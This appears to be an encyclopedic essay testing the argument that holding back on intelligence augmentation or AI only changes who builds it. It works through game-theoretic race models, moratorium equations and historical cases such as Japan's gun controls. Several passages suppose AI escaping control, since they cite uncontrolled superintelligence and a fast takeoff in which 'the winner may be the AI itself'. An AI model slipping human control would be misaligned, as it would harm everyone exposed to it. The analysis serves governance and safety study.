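# Competitive pressure to develop intelligence augmentation first: does holding back only change who builds it?

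## The argument and what it assumes

Intelligence augmentation means raising human intelligence, either biologically, such as by choosing among embryos, or by connecting people to machines, such as through brain implants. One argument for developing it soon is based more on competition than on its merits. If one person, company or country declines to build a powerful technology, the argument goes, another will build it. Holding back therefore changes only who builds it, so it is better to build it first. This "replacement argument" applies equally to warships, bombs and brain implants, so we can test it against history.

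In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He was speaking about the creation of minds greater than human ones, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

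### Vinge's four routes

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. Interfaces might become so intimate that the user counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural intellect. In the first route, artificial intelligence, engineers build a new mind. The others start, more or less, from minds that already exist. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), his name for intelligence augmentation, and extended the term to bioscience in a later talk (Vinge 2005).

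He thought IA would be easier than AI because the hardest design problems are already solved in human beings, and building on them ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Most of the developers doing this work did not think of it as amplification. He also expected advances in AI and IA to help each other, so an actor who renounces one and pursues the other may be advancing both.

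Vinge had hoped that IA would be the clearly safer path, but he could not show that it was. Augmenting individuals, he wrote, creates "a rather sinister elite." Millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder. Who comes first therefore matters more with augmentation than with most inventions, because the winner is a person or small group with ordinary human motives and greater means to act on them.

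Vinge's claim about forbidding is stronger than it looks, because he thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and lived in deadly fear of it. Restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology or to do so later, is unilateral if one actor does it alone and coordinated if rivals do it together. Vinge's claim treats the two as the same. The "someone else" is easy to identify when one country holds back alone, but when all governments forbid a technology, it has to be a cheat, a firm or a hidden laboratory. Whether one exists depends on how well governments can monitor compliance. Vinge gave no examples or figures for either situation.

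He also thought people could still influence the outcome. He compared them to whoever sets off an avalanche, because they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions." In the 2005 talk he still thought there were very good arguments that bans on research are futile. But he advised encouraging public work on IA, since nobody could ban secret military work on it, and letting as many people as possible benefit, which is different from building it first and keeping it.

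### Five premises

Spelled out, the replacement argument rests on something like this:

1. At least one rival is able and willing to build the technology.
2. The rival would have it about as soon.
3. In the rival's hands it would do at least as much harm.
4. One's own work does not speed the rival's.
5. Coming second is costly.

The replacement probability is the chance that, if one actor holds back, someone else builds the technology within the period that matters. It depends on whether others are both able and willing to build it, and an actor may be one without being the other. The more actors are able to build the technology, the less one actor's refusal matters. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, pointed out that building nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, scarce materials and closely guarded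 information, whereas the genetics, nanotechnology and robotics he feared would require only knowledge that small groups could get.

The time gained when one actor holds back is how much later the technology arrives as a result. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to expect little delay in some fields. Researchers had the basic ideas behind training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing power was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was bound to find what worked. When everyone is waiting for the same input, one laboratory's refusal gains weeks. The time gained should be longer when one actor is far ahead, or when it is the only one paying for the slow and expensive part.

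The premise about harm is the one that actors are least able to judge. Vinge reported that his friend Mike Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, there was only one person he would trust to go first, and then patted himself on the chest. Every competitor can claim to be the one to trust. If two rivals each try to build first because each believes it is the safer of the two, at least one of them is wrong.

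Work on a technology can speed up a rival's work in two ways. The first is copying from the leader, in which the rival gains from the leader's work through publication, purchase, espionage or imitation. In frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the strongest models, therefore give rivals something to learn from just by selling access. The second way is race dynamics, in which each competitor's fear of losing leads all of them to move faster or take more risk than they would alone. Formal race models express this process in equations. Vinge described one such case, arguing that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour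 the more dangerous design.

The argument also depends on how much an actor loses if a rival gets the technology first. The runner-up might lose only a few years of sales, or the rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Vinge himself remarked that in today's world losers adopt the winners' tricks and find a place in the winners' enterprises. Easy copying therefore weakens the replacement argument in two ways, since it makes leading more dangerous and reduces what the runner-up loses.

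Some of these premises can defeat the argument if they alone are false. If no rival is both able and willing to build the technology, holding back prevents the harm, and the only reason left to build is the benefit. If one's own work is what enables the rival, building causes the outcome it was meant to prevent. A long enough delay can also defeat the argument, provided someone uses the time. But the argument needs only one of the two premises about the rival's harm and about coming second. A government no more careful than its enemy may still fear domination, and a company that would lose nothing by coming second may still want to keep the technology from careless developers. If both premises fail, it makes sense to let the other side go first.

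### An illustrative accounting

A simple calculation shows how the premises trade off. The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the results matters. Let H(self) be the expected harm if the actor builds, including harm from rivals who copy its work, and H(other) the expected harm if a rival builds instead. Let p be the replacement probability, L the loss from coming second, V the value of the time gained, and B the benefit the actor forgoes by not building.

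Building costs H(self). Holding back costs H(other) and L, but only with probability p. It also costs B for certain, and the value of the time gained comes off the bill. Holding back is the better course when its total is the smaller, or, with V moved across to keep both sides positive, when

H(self) + V > p × (H(other) + L) + B

This example sets H(self) at 10, H(other) at 12, L at 3, V at 2 and B at 1. The rival is somewhat more dangerous than oneself and coming second is harmful, so these starting values favour building. The first row below uses them with p at 0.9, and each later row changes one thing from the first.

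| Change | H(self) + V | p × (H(other) + L) + B | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.9) | 12 | 14.5 | Build |
| Replacement is a coin toss (p = 0.5) | 12 | 8.5 | Hold back |
| The time gained is worth more (V = 6) | 16 | 14.5 | Hold back |
| Copying by rivals adds to the harm (H(self) = 13) | 15 | 14.5 | Hold back |
| The rival is more careful (H(other) = 6) | 12 | 9.1 | Hold back |
| Coming second costs nothing (L = 0) | 12 | 11.8 | Hold back, barely |

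With the starting values, building comes out ahead only if the replacement probability is above about 0.73, so it isn't enough for a rival to be more likely than not to build. With V at 6, building doesn't come out ahead even if a rival is certain to build, because both sides come to 16 at p = 1. Someone can therefore accept that the technology is coming whatever they do and still have reason to wait, if the wait is long and people use the time.

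The slogan "someone else will do it anyway" supports less than its users tend to suppose. It removes a reason against building but doesn't supply one in favour. Suppose replacement is certain and immediate, the rival is exactly as dangerous, coming second has no disadvantage and there is no benefit to forgo. Both sides then equal H(self), so the result is a tie. A reason to build has to come from the rival being more dangerous, from the disadvantage of coming second or from the benefit, and each of those needs its own evidence.

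The inequality is crude. It counts V in full whether or not a rival ever builds, and it assumes the actor's choice has no effect on p, although a visible refusal might make others less afraid or tempt them to build. B is also smaller if the rival will sell the product to everyone.

### Inevitability and relinquishment

The replacement argument often rests on a stronger belief, that technologies arrive whatever anyone decides. Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of this belief, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and returned to it in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give. On this view, neglecting a line of research does not block a capability for good, because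 either someone reaches it by an indirect route or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of effort, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do. Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no timescale. It pushes the replacement probability towards 1 over an unlimited future, whereas a government deciding on a weapons programme cares about the next ten or twenty years. Bostrom also left open most of what a decision to wait could affect: the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs that surround them, and whether anyone uses a capability once it exists.

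Dafoe's work supplies the mechanism that the conjecture lacks. As a graduate student he took up technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians and sociologists of technology had mostly dropped the idea because, when they looked closely, they saw people making choices without being forced by machines. Dafoe thought they were looking at too small a scale. He argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that a group can live as it likes for a while, but its way of life needs resources, and sooner or later a neighbour competes for them. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the rest must adopt it too or lose ground. In his phrasing, a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

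Competitive pressure can work without a war, because people foresee what competition would do to them and adjust beforehand, much as engineers use a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a series of aeroplanes. Dafoe gives the example of electricity in Britain, which he took from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept small local power systems, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, until their cost became excessive around the Second World War and the country adopted a national grid.

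This argument explains well why restraint tends not to last. It is a weaker guide to any single decision, because selection of this kind can take generations. Japan's turn away from firearms, Dafoe's main case, lasted about two centuries, and he describes the choice as limited in time, which does not mean there was no choice. He also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

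The same reasoning is a problem for people who want to change the order in which technologies arrive rather than stop them. Developing intelligence augmentation before advanced AI would be an instance of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts how far anyone can carry it out. Someone would have to identify two feasible next steps, find one that others are not already pursuing, and predict where each leads. He points out that knowing even one feasible next step is enough to found a good business, so two are unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

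Critics answer that technologies seem inevitable partly because people are used to thinking of them that way. Dotson (2015) examined the social processes that lead citizens to believe a technology is obligatory or unavoidable, and also looked at Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation." The criticism has some force against the replacement argument in particular, since rivals build partly because they expect each other to. If each of two governments starts a programme only because it expects the other to, both predictions come true even though neither had to. Dafoe replies that people who want to change the course of events need to understand accurately where the system will resist them, or they will waste their effort.

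Joy went further than the critics and proposed to stop. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics alarmed him because their products could self-replicate, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He considered shields and found them unworkable or as dangerous as the threat, and he also dismissed escape into space. He settled on what he called relinquishment, limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By Joy's account, the reasoning was that such weapons would take an enormous effort to create and that others could then duplicate them easily. This directly contradicts the premise that one's own work does not speed a rival's.

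Joy partly saw a difficulty with his proposal. The low cost that makes these technologies frightening also raises the replacement probability and makes coordinated restraint hard to police. Inspectors have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and Joy conceded that his three fields do not divide into military and commercial work the way nuclear technology more or less did. He called for verification on an unprecedented scale and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He did not explain what a country should do in the meantime if it suspected that others were cheating.

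Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had worried Joy, was more hopeful. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through," with the caveat that people have always accused him of optimism. Joy found those odds appalling. Someone who shares Kurzweil's expectation of near-immortality will see holding back as a very large loss, and so may favour building even where no rival exists. Part of the disagreement was therefore not about whether someone else would build the technology instead. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that first appeared at Extropy.org and later on Kurzweil's website, attacked Joy's thinking about relinquishment as unrealistic, which is closer to Vinge's complaint.

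The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), distinguished two reasons for that pessimism that are often given together. Unilateral restraint looks unlikely because a strong technology offers such great advantages, and because a developer that delays might let "less scrupulous" ones take the lead. Coordinated restraint looks unlikely because rivals find it hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban. Maas thinks both judgments may be too gloomy. Restraint looks rarer than it was because people can see the weapons that arms control failed to prevent, but tend to overlook those that were never built.

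### Four questions for the cases

No archive holds the harm that a technology would have done in other hands. Much of the rest of the accounting does leave traces, in dated tests, purchase records, intelligence files and lost wars. Four questions get at it:

- Did someone else build it? This bears on the replacement probability.
- How much later? This is the time gained, though its value depends on what people did with it.
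- Did one side's work speed the other's? If it did, the harm from building includes some of what the rival went on to do.
- What did coming second cost?

The answers need care, especially the first. A single case gives a yes or a no, not a probability. A "no" is ambiguous, because rivals may have been able to build the technology and chosen not to, or it may never have worked. Maas warns that later observers too readily assume it never worked, and suppose that a state which gave up a weapon would have raced for it had it seen any chance of success. A "yes" can also mislead, if the rival began only because it saw, or wrongly believed, that the other side had already started.

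## What models of technology races say about holding back

Defenders of the replacement argument often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two rivals decide separately whether to race or hold back, and each does better by racing, whatever the other does. That result depends on the payoffs, and modest changes in the rivals' beliefs can reverse it.

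### Three games between the same rivals

Take two rivals, A and B, and an invented scale on which higher numbers are better. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 4. Racing also endangers everyone, so each side that races takes d off both payoffs, where d is the expected harm from an accident. With d at 1, the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

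| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by racing (7 rather than 6), and if B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than −1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 6 each they would have got if both had held back.

Now suppose both come to believe that racing is more dangerous, and d rises to 3:

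| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. A prefers to hold back if B does, but to race if B races. If both hold back or both race, neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so either outcome is stable. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

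With d at 5, holding back is best regardless:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −5, 3 |
| A races | 3, −5 | −6, −6 |

A would now rather let B race alone than add a second source of danger. The usual name for this pattern is No Conflict, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests based on standard two-player games, includes a game of that name.

The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when d exceeds 2, the extra reward for racing alone. It stops being a stag hunt when d exceeds 4, the reward a side gives up by holding back while the other races. Beliefs about the prize therefore matter as much as beliefs about the danger. If being left behind paid 2 instead of 0, holding back would be best whatever the other side did as soon as d exceeded 2. It also matters whether a second racer adds to the danger. If B racing alone makes disaster as likely as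 if both raced, A gains no safety by holding back and should race too, however large d is.

Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the technology's risks, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, that rushing to build AI can be the losing move. In a classic arms race, two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gets ahead, but whichever stops will lose. One side could in principle win that race, but with AI, Grace wrote, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. She also noted that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, so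 a company may be in a prisoner's dilemma when the public is not.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute that case. One of their objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### Racing to the Precipice

The tables treat racing as a single choice, but a racer can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how careful competing AI teams would be:

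1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

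The simplest case has two teams, with e and μ both at 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose both have chosen the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and each extra win is worth s. The cut also makes its AI one point less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain (s) equals the loss (1/2) when s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

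If each team learns its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%. If the teams also learn each other's capability, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, which is the most caution it can take without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions. The lead averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

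The formulas give these risks when one thing changes at a time:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk always falls when teams feel less enmity or when skill matters more. Extra teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge or agree on common aims, and favouring lines of research where cutting corners gains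 little.

Their set-up also allows a calculation they did not make. In the simplest case, if one team moves from a safety level of 1/2 to complete safety while the other stays at 1/2, the careful team wins only one time in eight. The risk of disaster still falls, from 50% to about 44%, because those wins are safe. Restraint mostly changes who builds the AI, as the replacement argument predicts, and it halves the careful team's chance of a safe win, from 25% to 12.5%.

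The result is very different if the rival learns of the commitment, and believes it, before choosing its own safety level. The rival then has less need to skimp on safety, so its best choice is to raise its safety level to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The committed team wins a third of the time, always safely, so it does better than it did by racing. But once the rival is more careful, the committed team would gain by secretly cutting its own precautions, so the commitment must be hard to break.

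### How decisive the race is, and who knows what

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for it. They kept the rule that a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, but made the chance that state i beats state j

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

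The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety doesn't improve those odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the better performer is more likely to win. Openness about capabilities can help or harm. States that learn they are close both cut corners on safety, but if they learn they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader can be careful. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, open information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The finding that information is hazardous therefore depends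 partly on the assumption that the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the effect of open information. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress. President Eisenhower did not prioritise speed until October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed how close the race was. The first American satellite went up in January 1958, after a failed attempt in December. The example fits their model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it is a weak test.

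They also considered races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. Each side then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both become less safe. A state that wrongly thinks success is close and certain may also see m as high and take risks that gain it little, which is why they warn against hype.

### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant thinking. Their preprint, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, gives two states a choice between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of losing control if the racer wins. Four parameters determine what they do:

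- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) covers doubt about whether anyone can build the technology. In the equations it makes a lead count for less.

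The model has four outcomes, which the researchers call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. Trust is the stag hunt, where each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two equal states, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

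| Assumptions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

In the first row, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause while the other races, it has to think losing control is nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Between these thresholds, whether a state pauses depends largely on whether it trusts the other to pause too. A smaller prize or more uncertainty narrows the gap between them.

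Suppose instead that the race is unequal, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the game is Subversion. The leader is likely to win anyway and does not want the risk, but the laggard can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

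Aditya Sinha, in a 2026 column for The New Indian Express, inferred from the preprint that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply will not end it. The formulas partly support him, because a wider gap raises the value of C at which the laggard would pause. But a wider gap also lowers the laggard's chance of winning, which may be all the leader wants. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, were more hopeful about laggards. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

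In the Leuven equations, two states that both pause still get superintelligence, with no risk, and one of them still wins. The "moratorium" is therefore slow, perfectly safe development, and the thresholds leave out what a state would lose if a ban meant going without the technology. The claim that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely also has weaker support than the mathematics. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people see greater danger, but none of these measures how any government weighs C against W. The Future of Life Institute, where two of the seven researchers work, campaigns for a prohibition.

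### Rivals who can watch each other

*Racing to the Precipice* and the Leuven model are both played in a single round, whereas real competitors can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is low relative to the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

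A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. When danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not. When danger is intermediate, either can be an equilibrium, and when it is high, racing cannot. Firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can secretly build up capabilities before releasing them.

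Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the same problem for three AI companies going from a system that automates software engineering for machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies take 18 months if they race, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suits their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. Gan took both racing figures from a scenario rather than estimating them.

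In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power going to research, from 50% to 25%, arrives only about four months later, because its total computing power keeps growing. With three companies, a small step back by one makes the others slow down if the prize for leading is more than three times what each company keeps without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With only two companies, the rival always slows down, but less than it would under a common rule.

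Gan also found a case in which copying from the leader slows a race. If every company published its findings immediately, no one could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and only in part, and Gan left foreign rivals out of the model.

### Is there a finish line?

Most of these models assume a prize for coming first. Scott Alexander questioned that assumption in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, he wrote, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread the same way. Alexander thinks people remember the race for nuclear weapons because it was unusual. A country either has the bomb or does not. He considers stealth bombers more typical, because America's rivals just had somewhat worse planes. If AI resembles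 the bomber, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can steal the technology to catch up.

In the Leuven model, if the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1, a joint pause is stable once W falls below about 0.4, even if the lost prize is the only harm from losing control. Once W falls below about 0.1, pausing is each state's best choice whatever the other does.

The case for a finish line depends on AI improving AI. Once systems can do the work of AI researchers, their owner can run many copies at high speed to build better systems, which speed up the work further. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of "robust military superiority." Mateusz, writing for the research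 group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

Alexander doubted that such a rapid takeoff would happen while computing power was the limiting resource. That doubt needs more defence now, because by September 2026 Amodei was arguing, according to Sinha's column, that AI was already building its next generation and that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Alexander's other objection applies even if a fast takeoff is possible. Everyone he knew who believed in one expected it to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct the system before a vastly stronger version replaced it. On that view, the scenario in which a race would have the clearest winner is also the one in which the winner is least likely to survive.

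Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of an American race often treat as one: that AI could give a superpower this kind of dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying would still be its best option once rivals had reacted. He concentrates on whether dominance is achievable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel Island, where a few inhabitants with Stone Age tools have driven off outsiders. The island is a weak comparison, as he partly concedes, because no industrial country has had much reason to take control of it. The wars are better evidence that superior force does not easily produce control, though they do not show whether a much stronger power would also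 fail.

A race for dominance can also go badly if neither side can achieve it. Mateusz describes two heavily armed blocs in a standoff like the Cold War, but with better weapons, in which neither side wins. If both sides believe dominance is achievable, each has a reason to attack before the other achieves it. The more strongly they believe that coming second would be ruinous, the more dangerous the race becomes, even for the leader.

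### What the payoffs assume

These models assume that a rival will build, so they are not independent evidence that one will. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that some team always wins, and that it wins no later if another team is careful. Those assumptions set the replacement probability to 1 and the time gained to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry into the race for granted, and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. They also leave out spying, so in their model one side's progress cannot speed up the other's.

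Numbers can be misleading in a similar way. The companies in Gan's model race at exactly the pace he expected because he adjusted the value of a head start until they did. He says so, and varies the inputs to see which results hold. The payoffs for the Leuven states and for the invented rivals A and B are also choices that a critic can change.

Experiments can check whether people behave as the equations suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe development can arise from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk.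 However, the experimenters set the payoffs, and the risk fell on the individual who took it, so the game differs from one in which a single disaster ruins everyone.

Two governments will both race if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or if they are in a stag hunt and do not trust each other, so observing a race does not show which game they are in. In a stag hunt, convincing evidence that one side has stopped would be enough to make the other stop, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to change the rewards or be able to enforce an agreement. To tell the games apart, one has to know what each government believed about its rival and what it would have done if it had believed something else.

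## Japan's guns and China's ocean fleets

People most often cite Japan's guns and China's ocean-going fleets as examples of a country abandoning a technology. Japan made muskets in great numbers in the sixteenth century but few by the eighteenth. China sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean until 1433 and then stopped. In both cases Western warships eventually arrived with better weapons. Supporters of holding back can therefore point out that restraint lasted for centuries, and opponents can reply that it ended badly. Historians have since corrected much of both stories.

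### How Japan took up guns and then controlled them

In 1543, Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. He bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). By 1545, smiths in three places on the main island were making muskets.

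Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, so every lord had rivals who might buy guns if he did not. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners. The traditional figure is 10,000, though he probably had fewer. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30% of its troops. At the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, the Date family of Sendai fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of 2,670.

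Tokugawa Ieyasu, the victor at Sekigahara, founded a line of shoguns, or military rulers, who governed Japan until 1868. Many of the lords he now ruled had fought against him. In 1607 his government made the town of Nagahama the only authorised centre of gunmaking, and smiths there had to report orders to the capital, Edo, before they could sell. Officials later paid the smiths a stipend even when they made nothing, to keep them from looking for other customers. The shoguns also made the lords leave their wives and heirs in Edo as hostages and spend long periods there themselves, at great expense. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns entering Edo and hostages leaving it.

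Output did not fall at once. Smiths in Sakai, who kept working despite Nagahama's monopoly, made 3,883 guns in 1653. Their output peaked in the middle of the century because officials were beginning to license guns for hunting and farm use. By about 1700 they were making five hundred a year or fewer. Two sources interpret the figures for Nagahama differently. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, describes a government order, still standing in 1673, for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) gives the same numbers as the town's whole output from 1625 to 1673, which is about eight guns a year.

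### What Japan gave up

The best-known account in English is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and went back to the sword. He attributed much of this to the samurai, the warrior class, who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. According to Kirkus Reviews' (1979) summary of his argument, Japan effectively abolished guns without ever formally banning them.

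Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind. A text published by the Nippon Foundation quotes him calling Japan's experiment a model for a world trying to control them. He also thought Japan had proved that a no-growth economy is compatible with prosperous and civilised life. In *a giant step back*, the historian Watt (1979) liked Perrin's book but could not see how the experiment proved that.

Japanese historians have rejected its central claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence that peasants kept guns throughout the period and often had more than the samurai did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. After the Shimabara uprising of 1637–38, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in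 1639. One estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across the country. Because that estimate is based on the number of samurai, the true figure may be much higher.

David Howell, one of the few historians outside Japan whom Enomoto credits with refuting Perrin, studied guns in the villages around Edo. He found that for most of the period, people saw them as farm tools for scaring or killing animals that damaged crops. Villages controlled them closely. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. Peasants who rose up against their lords fired guns as signals but hardly ever at people, and the lords generally did not fire on them. According to Howell, people began to treat village guns as weapons again in the 1840s because they feared outlaws.

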